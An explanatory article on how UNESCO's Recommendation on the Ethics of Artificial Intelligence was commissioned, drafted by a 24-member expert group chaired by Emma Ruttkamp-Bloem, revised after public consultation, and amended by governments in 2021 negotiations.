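# The UNESCO Expert Group That Drafted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence

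## Why UNESCO commissioned the text and whom it appointed to write it

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a set of non-binding norms for governments, with four values, ten principles and eleven areas of policy. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it in November 2021.

Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's Director-General, appointed 24 outside experts in March 2020 to write the first drafts. The group, known as the Ad Hoc Expert Group (AHEG), elected Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria in South Africa, as its chair. It completed one draft in May 2020 and, after a public consultation, a second in September. UNESCO's permanent staff, the Secretariat, then revised the second draft to incorporate governments' written comments, and governments negotiated the revised text in 2021. This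 division of work between experts, staff and governments follows from rules much older than UNESCO's interest in AI.

### What a UNESCO recommendation is

UNESCO's member states can set international norms through a convention or a recommendation. A convention is a treaty that legally binds the states that ratify it, while a recommendation is not ratified. The rules of procedure that accompany UNESCO's *Constitution of the United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization* (1945) define a recommendation as a text in which the General Conference, the assembly of all the member states, "formulates principles and norms for the international regulation of any particular question" and invites states to apply them by whatever laws or other steps suit their own constitutions.

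A convention is also harder to pass than a recommendation, because it needs two thirds of the votes in the Conference rather than a simple majority. If a draft convention wins a majority but falls short of two thirds, the Conference may convert it into a draft recommendation.

A recommendation still requires some work from governments. Under the rules as amended up to 1995, each state must submit it to the competent national authorities within a year of the end of the session and report to the Conference on what it has done. UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), the working document the Secretariat prepared for the experts' first meeting, expected a report on the AI recommendation roughly every four years. The Conference can comment on the reports and circulate its comments, but the rules provide for no stronger pressure. After the adoption, a news agency report, IPS's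 *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), described the text as one that states can apply on a "voluntary" basis. This is right about the norms but not quite right about the reporting, which is required.

### COMEST's case for a new text

Before the Conference can consider a proposal of this kind, it needs a preliminary study of the technical and legal aspects. The Executive Board, a smaller body of member states that oversees UNESCO between sessions, must also examine the proposal at least ninety days before the Conference opens. For AI, much of the thinking came from the World Commission on the Ethics of Scientific Knowledge and Technology (COMEST), a standing body of eighteen independent scholars who advise UNESCO.

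COMEST had worked on the ethics of new technologies since its first session, in Oslo in 1999. It published a report on robotics ethics in September 2017 and a *Preliminary Study on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in February 2019. The *Preliminary Study*, written by COMEST's Extended Working Group on the Ethics of AI, recommended that UNESCO create a standard-setting instrument. UNESCO announced the recommendation on 6 March 2019 and said that the study would open the discussion with governments at the Board's April meeting. The press release survives in UP' Magazine's *Participants at UNESCO World Conference on Artificial Intelligence call for rights-based governance* (2019). Two more preliminary studies followed that year, one in March on technical and legal aspects and one in July on a possible instrument.

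COMEST thought that no global instrument covered all the fields in which people develop and apply AI, according to UNESCO's later summary of the study on its web page *Ethics of artificial intelligence*. The OECD, the G20, the European Commission's expert group, the engineers' association IEEE and the drafters of the Montreal Declaration had already written guidelines. UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), the experts' May version, lists these and many more in its preamble. UNESCO objected that none of them was truly global and that people applied them unevenly.

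COMEST concentrated on the fields in UNESCO's own remit, and the experts took over its findings when they set out the scope of the May version:

- In education, AI changes what schools prepare people for, because it changes the labour market. It may also change teaching itself, and it means that engineers need some training in ethics.
- In science, it unsettles ideas of what counts as understanding or explaining something, and so of how far a decision can rest on scientific results.
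- In culture, it can help creative industries, but it can also concentrate content, data and income in the hands of a few firms.
- In communication, machine translation may affect the diversity of languages, and AI both spreads disinformation and helps to detect it.

COMEST also added peace, sustainability, gender equality and the particular challenges facing Africa as themes that cut across every field. This selection helps explain why UNESCO wanted its own text, since a body concerned with trade or product safety would not start with cultural diversity and the future of journalism.

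The study also listed twelve generic principles drawn from existing conventions and literature: human rights, inclusiveness, flourishing, autonomy, explainability, transparency, awareness and literacy, responsibility, accountability, democracy, good governance, and sustainability. The Secretariat also gave the experts a list of fifteen principles on which a United Nations round table had provisionally reached consensus at about the same time. Both lists include transparency, explainability, responsibility, accountability and some form of inclusion. Only COMEST's list includes democracy, flourishing, sustainability and public literacy. It has no separate entries for privacy, safety, security and fairness, which are on the round table's list, although human rights would cover at least privacy. COMEST was thinking more about AI's effects on society than about whether a given system works properly.

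Some of the twelve principles need definitions to tell them apart. COMEST used "responsibility" to mean that developers and companies should consider ethics when they build a system, and "accountability" to mean that arrangements should exist for tracing an AI-driven decision to someone who answers for it. The Secretariat warned the experts that other writers use both words differently, and that such lists rarely settle which principle takes priority when two conflict. For instance, a larger dataset may reduce bias but weaken privacy.

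### The decision of November 2019

The General Conference approved the proposal at its fortieth session, in resolution 40 C/37. Digital Policy Alert's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, dates the vote to 26 November 2019. The states called it "timely and relevant" for UNESCO to prepare an instrument "in the form of a recommendation", and asked the Director-General to submit a draft to the next session, in 2021. They also asked for enough intergovernmental consultations before then, according to UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021), the record of the later negotiations.

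The Secretariat argued that UNESCO was the right body because it has nearly every state as a member and is the only United Nations agency with a mandate for the social and human sciences alongside education, natural science, culture and communication. It also noted that governments at the World Summit on the Information Society, in 2003 and 2005, had asked UNESCO to lead international work on the ethics of the information society, and that the UN General Assembly confirmed this in 2015.

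The absence of the United States and Israel seriously weakened the claim to universality. Both had left UNESCO in 2018, according to *ユネスコ（UNESCO）の動向と我が国の協力について* (2025) from Japan's education ministry, MEXT. The United States, home to many of the most important AI companies, therefore had no vote on whether to commission the text. It rejoined in July 2023 and is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

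The Secretariat said less about why the text should be a recommendation rather than a convention, but the rules suggest most of the answer. A recommendation needs fewer votes and takes effect without years of ratification. It also suits a subject that keeps changing. The Secretariat wanted a text flexible enough to cover new risks, and the experts argued in their preamble that ethical principles can give guidance where the law has not kept up with technology. However, a government can vote for the norms and then do very little about them. This may have appealed to states that disagree about surveillance, for example, but that is a guess, and no government gave it as a reason.

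There is little trace of open resistance in 2019. IPS reported that Azoulay, once the project was over, recalled early doubts about it. The closest thing to a reservation attributed to governments comes from the 2021 negotiations, where UNESCO's rapporteur noted that member states wanted the text to complement existing instruments and not duplicate them. Most of them also strongly supported the draft, so this was more a condition than an objection. Quite possibly, states with deeper worries saw no need to fight over a text that would not bind them and that they would have the chance to amend.

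### What UNESCO asked the experts to do

The working document of April 2020 gave the expert group two tasks. The first was to write a complete draft by the end of April, good enough for UNESCO to translate and send straight to consultation. The second was to revise that draft after the consultation and report to the Director-General by mid-September. For this second task, UNESCO planned a five-day meeting in late August or early September, which member states could attend as observers.

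With or without the pandemic, UNESCO could give its experts only about half a year, a very short time for a global text on a disputed subject. It had promised the text for 2021, and its rules require governments to have the Director-General's preliminary report at least fourteen months before the session that will vote on the text. That session opened on 9 November 2021, according to *UNESCOのAI倫理勧告* (2022) by Japan's communications ministry (総務省), so the report was due by 9 September 2020. The experts finished their second text on 7 September.

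The Secretariat said the group was to be "independent when deciding on the content and structure of the draft text". The same paragraph reserved the final text for representatives of the member states, after negotiations in 2021. A few smaller provisions also limited the group's independence. The experts had to consider UNESCO and United Nations sources, while those of other organisations were optional. The Secretariat was to "finalize the work on the second draft" before it went to governments. The working document also gave the experts an outline of the text and tables of possible principles. None of this forced a conclusion on them, but with only a few weeks to write, they were likely to use a good deal of the outline.

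### The twenty-four

Azoulay chose the members, whom UNESCO's rapporteur described as independent experts appointed for geographical balance across all UNESCO's regions. UNESCO's announcement, carried in India Education Diary's *Amandeep Singh Gill appointed on UNESCO Panel focusing on Ethics of Artificial*, adds that they were women and men of diverse cultural backgrounds who knew both the technology and its ethics. Neither account mentions an open call for candidates or nominations by governments. Azoulay personally invited at least one member, the Brazilian roboticist Edson Prestes, according to *Edson Prestes joins Unesco's Ethics of Artificial Intelligence group*, a notice from his professional society, IEEE RAS.

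Under UNESCO's general rules for ad hoc expert committees, the Director-General may choose the experts, with or without consulting governments informally first, or may ask governments to choose them. Either way, the experts serve in a private capacity and represent nobody. The AI group's name and task suggest that these rules applied to it. If they did, a government could have proposed a member without compromising that member's formal status. It is unknown whether any government did so.

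UNESCO names nine of the members on its web page. Six formed the bureau, a small steering committee that the members elected online: Ruttkamp-Bloem as chair, Sang Wook Yi as rapporteur, and Constanza Gomez Mont, Irena Nesterova, Golestan (Sally) Radwan and Peter-Paul Verbeek as vice-chairs. The other three, Robert Kroplewski, Julie Owono Assevini and Yi Zeng, coordinated working groups during the drafting, as did Ruttkamp-Bloem, Radwan and Verbeek. Prestes, Amandeep Singh Gill of India and Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a Saudi computer scientist listed in the United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence*, bring the total to twelve. Osamu Sudo, an emeritus professor of the University of Tokyo, was probably a thirteenth member. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) noted that he took part in the expert meetings from Japan, but did not explicitly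 call him a member.

The twelve are six women and six men, and four of the six people in the bureau were women. Beyond that, half a group is a poor basis for percentages, particularly as members who held office or attracted a press notice may not be typical. The individual careers are still informative:

| Member | Field | Posts |
|---|---|---|
| Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem | Philosophy | University of Pretoria; COMEST |
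| Edson Prestes | Robotics | Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul |
| Amandeep Singh Gill | International technology policy | I-DAIR, a digital health and AI collaborative; Graduate Institute, Geneva |
| Latifa Al-Abdulkarim | Computer science | King Saud University; the Shura Council, Saudi Arabia's parliament |

All four come from outside Europe and North America, which fits UNESCO's account of the balance it wanted. Three of them worked at universities, and none worked for an AI company. Gill had previously run the secretariat of the UN Secretary-General's panel on digital cooperation, and a follow-up meeting to that panel's report produced the fifteen principles mentioned above. So at least one expert already had inside knowledge of a major source in the group's reading pack.

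### The chair

Ruttkamp-Bloem came to AI from the philosophy of science, where she studied, among other topics, the role of machine learning in discovering and justifying scientific claims. By 2020 she was leading the ethics group at South Africa's Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research and sat on an African Union panel on emerging technologies. She had also just joined COMEST, after it had finished the study that led to the commission. A biography from the IAEA (2020), the UN's nuclear agency, lists her term as 2020 to 2023.

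In the University of Pretoria's *UP Philosophy professor joins prestigious UNESCO ethics commission* (2020), she said she wanted to make sure "that a voice from Africa is heard" in debates on the values that guide technology, and that she wanted frameworks and mechanisms that make AI trustworthy. Her research covered fairness in data, artificial morality, social robots, and AI's effects on children.

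After her election as chair, she was asked in Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI* why no global instrument existed yet. She pointed to the disruptive nature of the technology, the number of sectors it affects at once, and how unequally prepared countries are for it. This unequal preparation matters a good deal for a text addressed to almost every government, because a norm that Germany can apply next year may be out of reach for a state with no data protection authority.

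She also distinguished transparency, explainability and accountability, which people often confuse. For her, transparency concerns how a system's makers design, develop and deploy it, while explainability concerns why the system produced a given outcome. Accountability means that a human being is ultimately responsible for outcomes, which requires systems that someone can audit and trace. The Secretariat had warned the experts about confusion over these terms, so it was useful to have a chair whose profession involves drawing such distinctions. More generally, she held that humans should stay at the centre of their dealings with AI, and said that "the challenge is to become the best humans we can be very fast."

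Ruttkamp-Bloem, the chair, described the bureau's main task as finding efficient ways to bring in every member's expertise, which is closer to editing than to promoting her own theory. UNESCO had to agree on the dates of the group's second meeting with her and the bureau. Members served for 24 months, much longer than the drafting required and long enough to see the text through the negotiations.

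### How independent the group was

UNESCO called the experts independent, and the word can mean independent of governments or independent of UNESCO. The evidence for the first is better.

The members held no mandate from any state, and UNESCO stated on the cover of the May version that the text did not necessarily represent the views of its member states. Some members had ties to governments, however. Al-Abdulkarim has been an adviser on AI to the Saudi government and a member of the Shura Council, though the United Nations gives no dates and she may have taken up either role after 2020. 総務省's *AIネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員* (2024) lists Sudo as chair of the Japanese communications ministry's council on AI in December 2024, after the drafting. Such ties are hard to avoid in a group that includes people who know how governments use AI. They do not prove that anyone took instructions, but they are a reason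 to examine what the text says about state surveillance.

The Japanese government had a stake in the outcome and helped fund the experts, contributing to the working document and the drafting that followed. It later contributed to the second round of negotiations as well. But the text that reached the negotiators contained at least one provision that Japan did not like, a rule against giving AI systems legal personality, and the other governments kept it despite Japan's comment. This suggests that the funding did not give Japan a veto, although it does not rule out influence on other parts of the text.

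Independence from UNESCO is more doubtful. Azoulay ran the organisation that wanted the instrument, and she chose the people who would write it. COMEST had recommended the instrument, and the group's chair sat on COMEST. The Director-General also appoints COMEST's members, according to *Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni appointed to UNESCO's World Commission* (2020), a notice from SCAI, an AI institute at Sorbonne University. Someone who thought a global text on AI ethics premature, or thought UNESCO the wrong place for it, had little reason to join the group. But the member states had already decided in November 2019 that UNESCO should produce the text. Azoulay appointed the experts to carry out that decision, not to review it, so their freedom was limited to the text's content.

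## How the group wrote its draft and revised it after public consultation

In a working document of April 2020, UNESCO's Secretariat gave the experts an outline with three layers. A few "foundational values" would come first, as preconditions for everything else. Principles would apply these values to narrower areas of concern, and policy actions would set out how governments should put the principles into practice.

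The Secretariat suggested three foundational values: respect for human rights, leaving no one behind, and protection of the environment. It argued hardest for the environment. Its staff had found little about the subject in most lists of AI principles, although the main AI methods used ever more data and therefore ever more energy. They also thought UNESCO in particular could add to the global debate by giving the environment the same standing as human rights.

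Three of the Secretariat's other proposals matter for what came later:

- Gender equality should be a principle of its own. Bias in data is only part of the problem, since women also need access to training and a place among AI developers and company leaders.
- Governments should use an ethical impact assessment, a procedure for predicting how a system will affect people and planning how to prevent harm. A public body should ask whether to use AI at all before it asks which method to use.
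- Organisations should consider hiring ethics officers, possibly with the power to veto projects.

The Secretariat advised the experts not to attempt an authoritative definition of AI, because no consensus on one existed. It also warned that choosing principles would be easier than making them clear and workable, and wrote that the finished text should ideally be short. An annex contained a nearly empty outline of 45 paragraphs, with headings for the three values and spaces for ten principles and five policy actions.

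### Six weeks of drafting online

Because of the pandemic, the experts worked entirely online. They spent six weeks, from the end of March to the beginning of May, in working groups coordinated by six of the members. According to UNESCO's account, more than 40 observers from member states, UN bodies and other intergovernmental organisations attended the online discussions of 20 to 24 April and gave the experts written comments. Some governments therefore had a chance to influence the text before the public saw it. It is not known what these governments asked for, so parts of the May version may not have originated with the experts.

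The version dated 15 May, which UNESCO first issued in English only, has 111 paragraphs. The experts kept the Secretariat's three values and added human dignity, living in harmony and trustworthiness. They used "living in harmony" to mean that human beings depend on one another, so harm to some diminishes everyone, and that AI should not turn people against each other.

The draft listed twelve principles below the six values, in two groups. Eight concerned relations between people and AI: human flourishing, proportionality, human oversight, sustainability, diversity and inclusiveness, privacy, public awareness and literacy, and adaptive governance. The other four concerned the systems themselves: fairness, transparency and explainability, safety and security, and responsibility and accountability.

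Some of these principles set conditions for using AI. Under proportionality, anyone choosing an AI method would have to show that it was desirable and proportionate to the aim, did not infringe excessively on the foundational values, and suited the context. Under human oversight, people could hand over control to a system in limited circumstances, but the decision to do so had to remain theirs, and a person or an existing legal entity had to be responsible for the results.

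The eleven policy actions were longer and less orderly. The experts suggested certifying AI systems much as regulators certify medical devices, with stricter classes for more sensitive uses. They wanted governments to prevent monopolies in data and technology, retrain workers at risk, and assess the AI that public authorities buy or build. They also ruled out legal personality for AI systems, the provision Japan later objected to.

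The text gives some support to UNESCO's claim that the group was independent. The experts accepted the three-layer structure and kept the Secretariat's two questions about whether to use AI and which method to choose. But they did not keep the text short, and they doubled the number of values. They did not make gender equality a principle, spreading provisions for women across the sections on diversity, jobs, education and research instead. They also dropped the proposed veto for ethics officers and asked governments only to encourage companies to consider appointing such an officer.

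### Who took part in the consultation

UNESCO had planned to hold the consultation between May and July, but held it between the end of June and early August. The cover page of the experts' September draft, *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), lists three consultation channels and more than 50,000 comments in total.

The online public consultation opened on 15 July, according to The Business Standard's *Unesco starts global online public consultation on ethics of artificial intelligence*, and the deadline for comments was 31 July, according to Computer Weekly (2020). UNESCO received more than 800 responses.

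More than 500 people took part in regional and subregional meetings, which UNESCO ran online with local hosts. The hosts for one group of European states included Slovenia's education ministry and the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), which is based in Ljubljana under UNESCO's auspices, according to IRCAI's *UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI*. India Education Diary reported that UNESCO's offices in Cairo, Beirut and Rabat also organised three sessions in July for Arab youth aged 15 to 24.

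For the third channel, partner organisations held workshops at which citizens debated the draft. UNESCO put the attendance at about 500. The organisers' own study, *Le dialogue inclusif sur l’éthique de l’IA* (Noiseau, Lanteigne and colleagues, 2021), counted 611 people from 54 countries, with 287 at 37 full workshops and 324 at eleven shorter sessions that were half deliberation and half webinar. *ODAI UNESCO* (2020), a notice from Algora Lab, the Montreal research group that ran the project with the AI institute Mila, also gives more than 600. The organisers' figure is probably more accurate, since the counts for each type of session add up to the total. UNESCO may have used an early count. The workshop figures do not include the 800 or more written responses to the online survey.

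The United Nations' High-Level Committee on Programmes, through which UN bodies coordinate their work, discussed the draft on 29 July and produced a joint submission of 29 paragraphs. Individual UN agencies sent more detailed comments through the online platform.

Companies took part as well. In an announcement summarised by IFACCA, an international federation of arts councils, UNESCO named Google, Facebook and Microsoft among the participants, along with Stanford University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The announcement also mentioned experts from 155 countries, but it doesn't show how much any of them contributed.

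### What respondents wanted, and who was missing

The UN bodies liked the emphasis on human rights and the environment but had many complaints about the structure. In the UN High-Level Committee on Programmes' *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2020), they asked for fewer values and questioned the division of the principles into two groups. They did not see, for example, why fairness should count as a property of the technology. This was a good objection because, as they pointed out, an accurate algorithm can still discriminate if a welfare office uses it in a way that stops people in need from talking properly to a case worker.

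They also wanted the experts to explain what to do when principles conflict, give ethical impact assessment more prominence, and call more firmly for international law. They asked for more on children, migrants, labour rights and the position of poorer countries, but also for fewer policy actions and a simpler text. The experts probably could not have satisfied all of these requests at once.

Human rights groups focused more on the legal force of particular words. Global Partners Digital's *GPD responds to UNESCO consultation on ethics of artificial intelligence* (2020) recommended removing "fairness", "moral values" and "quality of life", arguing that these terms are subjective and have no clear international definition. The organisation also proposed a new principle of respect for human rights and wanted people to be able to challenge decisions made by AI systems.

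In its *Comments on the first version of a draft text of a Recommendation* (2020), the South Korean group Open Net Korea asked for a separate policy action on privacy but opposed the "right to be forgotten", which the experts had included among people's rights over their data. It argued that this right concerns information that is already public, and that the powerful can use it to hide injustices committed under colonial rule or dictatorship. The experts could not simply add every right that was requested, because some rights restrict others.

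The citizen workshops reached people who would not normally write to UNESCO, but the participants were not representative of the world's population. Noiseau and colleagues brought together nearly equal numbers of women and men, and 41% of those who answered a survey afterwards identified with a marginalised group. But 73% of participants had a university degree, 65% of the survey's respondents were aged 18 to 34, and none were aged 65 to 74. People without an internet connection could not take part. The organisers replied that they had wanted a range of arguments, not a representative sample. This is a fair defence of the workshops, but it also means that their results should not be described as world opinion.

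The most serious criticism came from Indigenous participants from several countries, who met in a separate session. They described UNESCO's consultation as tokenistic and felt that others had already decided the agenda and the outcome. They objected to being consulted near the end and asked UNESCO to involve Indigenous peoples genuinely and from the start. Noiseau and colleagues largely agreed. They knew of no earlier UNESCO consultation on AI specifically for Indigenous peoples, and the experts had written the May version without advice from Indigenous peoples.

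### Who could read 50,000 comments?

If nearly all the comments came from the roughly 800 online responses, each response averaged about 60 comments. A "comment" was therefore probably a remark on a single provision, and many were likely brief.

Even so, there were too many comments for the group to read. The experts started reviewing them in mid-August and met online from 31 August to 4 September to revise the text, a period of about three weeks. If the 24 experts had divided the 50,000 comments equally, each would have had to read about 100 a day and would have seen only about 4% of the total. Reading every comment, at one a minute, would have taken an expert over 800 hours, and three weeks has only 504.

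So other people must have sorted and condensed most of the material. IRCAI's *AI and Ethics* states that the centre wrote the report on the regional consultation it hosted and helped to synthesise the feedback from the other regional meetings. Local facilitators summarised each workshop discussion, and the organisers in Montreal then wrote a report to UNESCO. It is less clear who dealt with the online responses. The most likely candidates are the staff of UNESCO's Bioethics and Ethics of Science Section, which UNESCO credits with supporting the experts.

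UNESCO also helped to write the UN submission. According to the UN High-Level Committee on Programmes, it led a drafting group with eleven other UN bodies and offices. Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official in charge of social and human sciences, moderated the July meeting, and her office supported the expert group. Parts of the submission closely follow the Secretariat's April working document, including a sentence on solidarity and the examples of conflicts between principles, so UNESCO's staff in effect gave the experts some of the same advice twice, the second time in the name of the whole UN system.

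The consultation was still genuine. The other UN bodies had to agree to the submission, and its passages on children and labour rights seem to reflect their concerns. The experts also had the final say over their text, and more than 100 observers registered for the week in which they revised it. But UNESCO, its affiliated centre and its partners did much of the work of grouping the 50,000 comments and choosing which to include in a summary, which gave them far more influence than someone who wrote a single comment.

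### What changed between May and September

The September draft is longer, at 141 paragraphs, but has fewer headings: four values, ten principles and ten policy areas. The values changed most visibly:

| Value in the May version | Place in the September draft |
|---|---|
| Human dignity | Combined with human rights |
| Human rights and fundamental freedoms | Combined with human dignity |
| Leaving no one behind | Replaced by diversity and inclusiveness, previously a principle |
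| Living in harmony | Living in harmony and peace |
| Protection of the environment | Environment and ecosystem flourishing |
| Trustworthiness | An outcome of applying the principles |

The revised draft handles trustworthiness better. The experts now argued that it results from measures such as monitoring systems, requiring explanations and making someone answerable for harm. A government can take these steps, whereas it cannot do much with an instruction to be trustworthy. The experts also stopped dividing the principles into two groups and moved most of the material on human flourishing into the value on dignity and rights.

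The experts gave ethical impact assessment, the environment and gender their own policy areas. In April, the Secretariat had wanted all three to be more prominent. Ethical impact assessment moved from a long paragraph near the end of the policy actions to the first policy area, and public authorities would have to make their assessments open to the public. The environment had previously shared a section with culture. Under the new text, governments were to ensure that developers favour methods that use less data and energy. Gender received six paragraphs, with provisions for dedicated public funds and for action on pay gaps and women's place in company leadership. The experts also added a policy area on health, covering companion robots and people's right to know whether they are dealing with a living being or a machine.

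Several of these changes match requests in the UN submission, but other respondents may have made the same requests. Shared wording is better evidence of borrowing. Two sentences in the September draft are almost identical to sentences in the submission. One is about new technologies as a means of defending human rights, and the other is about "privacy-protective data access frameworks" for training AI. The second seems out of place under the principle of safety and security, perhaps because it was pasted in. The experts also now called the environment an "existential necessity" for humanity, a phrase from the Secretariat's working document that they had not used in May. Borrowings from published documents are easier to find than borrowings from hundreds of survey responses.

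Noiseau and colleagues claimed that the workshops also had some influence. They said the process had passed on several perspectives, including attention to international inequalities of power, local context, the emotional and relational effects of AI, and new recommendations on information and communication. The September draft does contain new passages on the emotional side of teaching, on patients' relationships with their families, and on hate speech and the media. The organisers also stressed an intersectional approach, which considers how different forms of discrimination combine. The experts listed many grounds of discrimination but did not use the term.

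Other respondents got mixed results. The experts kept "fairness" and "quality of life" despite Global Partners Digital's objections, but added the possibility of a remedy against unfair algorithmic decisions. They removed the phrase "right to be forgotten", as Open Net Korea had wanted, but replaced it with a right to have personal data erased.

Overall, the experts made the text more demanding. In May, they had written that transparency does not usually include sharing code or datasets. In September, they wrote that transparency may require sharing them where serious harm to human rights is foreseeable. They also wrote that governments should develop an international legal framework, rather than only consider one, and that humans should make the final decision in matters of life and death.

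The experts also removed the word "excessive" from the proportionality test, so that an AI method should not infringe on the foundational values at all. This was probably a mistake, because they accepted in a new paragraph that trade-offs between values are inevitable. They asked governments to resolve these trade-offs without compromising any value or principle, which is contradictory because a trade-off requires compromising at least one.

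In the May version, the experts called for continuous support for research into the safety and security risks of different approaches to "long-term AI", in order "to avoid catastrophic harms". UNESCO's September draft contains neither phrase. The commitment to safety research remained, and now covered AI technologies in general, but the experts no longer mentioned catastrophe as a reason for it. It is not known why they dropped this reason. Perhaps nobody could agree on what "long-term AI" meant. The UN bodies had complained about unclear terms in the May version, although "long-term AI" was not one of their examples.

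## What governments changed in the negotiation

UNESCO sent the September draft to its 193 member states and asked for written comments before 31 December 2020. Forty-eight states and two observers replied, with comments that included proposals for new wording. The Secretariat spent January and February 2021 working these into the draft. The revised version, the April 2021 text, went to governments in March, according to UNESCO's *Final report on the draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics* (2021).

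A special committee of legal and technical experts nominated by governments then negotiated the text online, from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June. About 300 people took part, representing 102 member states. The United States, which had left UNESCO, attended as an observer. Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait chaired the committee, and Kuwait and the Netherlands paid for the first session. Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia was UNESCO's rapporteur, and her report is the main record of who wanted what.

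In the five days of the April session, the delegates got through 25 of the 141 numbered paragraphs and left five of those in brackets because they had not agreed on the wording. In one of the five, they disagreed about whether to call AI systems "technological" or "socio-technological", which they settled in June by deleting the adjective. At April's pace, the other 116 paragraphs would have taken more than four working weeks, and the committee had one week left.

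The committee added informal talks between the two sessions. Over three weeks, 130 experts from 70 countries met on 12 days, for a little over 40 hours, and went through more than 300 amendments. That averages about eight minutes per amendment, but some paragraphs took hours of debate, so many amendments must have had much less. The experts could not decide anything in these talks, but in June the committee approved most of the results one paragraph at a time and then turned to the preamble.

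### The chair's rules

Al Mulla restricted which amendments the committee would discuss, and in April all the states accepted his criteria. An amendment had to be highly important to countries, concern the substance of the text, and preserve the effectiveness of a non-binding instrument. It could not deal with style, or with a point that delegates had already debated or could address elsewhere in the text.

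Iran proposed citing the Tunis Agenda, a 2005 UN agreement on the information society, after the deadline, and Al Mulla did not put the proposal up for discussion. He also refused to discuss new amendments on the assessment tools that Russia brought in June, and had Russia's concern entered in the report.

These rules favoured the existing draft. Any state that wanted softer language could expect to be told that the text was non-binding anyway. For example, Russia and Iran wanted the paragraph on open data to refer to domestic legislation. A large majority refused, partly because they had already agreed not to weaken the text. A state that lost an argument could still have its position recorded, which Russia did seven times and Iran six. This probably made it easier for both to let the text pass.

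### Which changes came from the Secretariat

The September draft had ten policy areas, and the adopted text has an eleventh, on communication and information. The rapporteur said the text submitted to the April session already had eleven, so the Secretariat added the new area in January or February. It is not known whether a government had asked for it.

Some of the material in the new area came from the experts' draft, which had put hate speech and the media under health and social well-being, and access to information under data policy. In the new area, UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the version the committee finished on 25 June, also says governments should ensure that online platforms tell users why they removed content and let them appeal, which the experts had not covered.

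In the June text, the paragraph on proportionality ends by stating that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". The experts' September draft had no such provision and did not mention surveillance at all.

The best evidence for the date comes from the human rights group Global Partners Digital. GPD's *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), published on the last day of the April session, criticised a sentence in that same paragraph about life-and-death decisions. It quoted the experts' September wording and did not mention social scoring, which the group would hardly have overlooked. In August, GPD's assessment of the final text, *UNESCO’s Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (2021), welcomed the ban as "additional language". Governments discussed this paragraph in the informal talks, so they most likely added the ban in the first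 three weeks of June.

The rapporteur did not record who proposed the ban on social scoring and mass surveillance, or any objection to it. This is surprising, because it became the best-known sentence in the Recommendation. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* reports that UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos defended the ban as protecting human rights but did not name any country. Perhaps no government thought the ban was about itself. The text defines neither social scoring nor mass surveillance, so a government can say that its own programme is something else.

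| Subject | September draft | June text | Probable date of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication and information | Spread over other policy areas | A policy area of its own | January–February, by the Secretariat |
| International legal framework for cooperation on AI | Governments should develop one | Paragraph removed | January–February, by the Secretariat |
| Social scoring and mass surveillance | Not mentioned | AI should not be used for either | June, by governments |
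| Final decision by a human | In matters of life and death | Also where effects are hard to reverse | June, by governments |
| Knowing that an algorithm was used in a decision | A right | People "should be fully informed" | June, by governments |
| Applying the Recommendation | "Appropriate steps" | "Appropriate steps", "on a voluntary basis" | June, by governments |

The second date is the least certain. The text that governments took into the informal talks already had 141 paragraphs, the same number as the final text, so the missing paragraph was probably gone by then.

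### Rights, ethics and law

Several disputes were about what counts as a right. Some states wanted to keep to the rights listed in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. The experts had written that people have a right to know when a decision is based on an algorithm. Governments removed the word "right" from that passage but kept it for privacy. The UK and Singapore preferred the Declaration's wording on privacy, which only rules out "arbitrary interference".

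Under the June text, people should be able to learn the reasons for a decision that affects their rights and put their case to a member of staff who can correct it. The experts' draft had only let them ask for an explanation. The June text no longer describes knowing whether one is dealing with a machine as a "right", but it lets users refuse and ask for a human. Because no court will enforce the text, procedures that officials can copy are probably more useful than the word "right".

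States disagreed more deeply about whether ethics should guide human rights law or follow it. The experts had written in the September preamble that ethical values can "powerfully shape" legal norms and give guidance where norms are unclear or do not yet exist. Some states feared readers would conclude that human rights were not fit for purpose and that ethics should replace them. Many others replied that the proposed amendments completely changed the passage's meaning.

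Ruttkamp-Bloem, the chair of the expert group, defended the experts' wording. She assured the delegates that nobody intended to replace the law, and said that ethical reflection helps people understand the issues. She gave another reason in *Trustworthiness of AI is mainly a socio-technical concept*, an interview with the Dutch research institute Rathenau Instituut, where she said that putting values at the centre had let the experts include perspectives from all over the world that a dominant "Northern vision" would have missed.

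Global Partners Digital took the opposite view, arguing that human rights law already largely covers problems such as discrimination and loss of privacy, and is more widely recognized than any ethical framework is likely to be. It warned that some governments see ethics as a way to avoid their legal obligations. This worry is fair for discrimination, where the law is well developed, but less convincing for questions on which the law gives much less guidance, such as how much energy a system should use or how a companion robot affects a child.

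The states insisted on a clear hierarchy with human rights law at the top. In the final wording, ethical values "can help develop and implement" policies and legal norms. The final text also omits the experts' remark about gaps in the law. The group was largely satisfied with this in August.

The experts had also hoped that shared ethical standards and international law would help in "harmonizing" AI legal norms worldwide. Some states objected that nobody had an international mandate to harmonize them, and that varied norms might even be useful because they leave room for improvement. The committee settled on "developing" norms instead. Russia reserved its position on that wording too, calling it premature before any international ethical standards existed.

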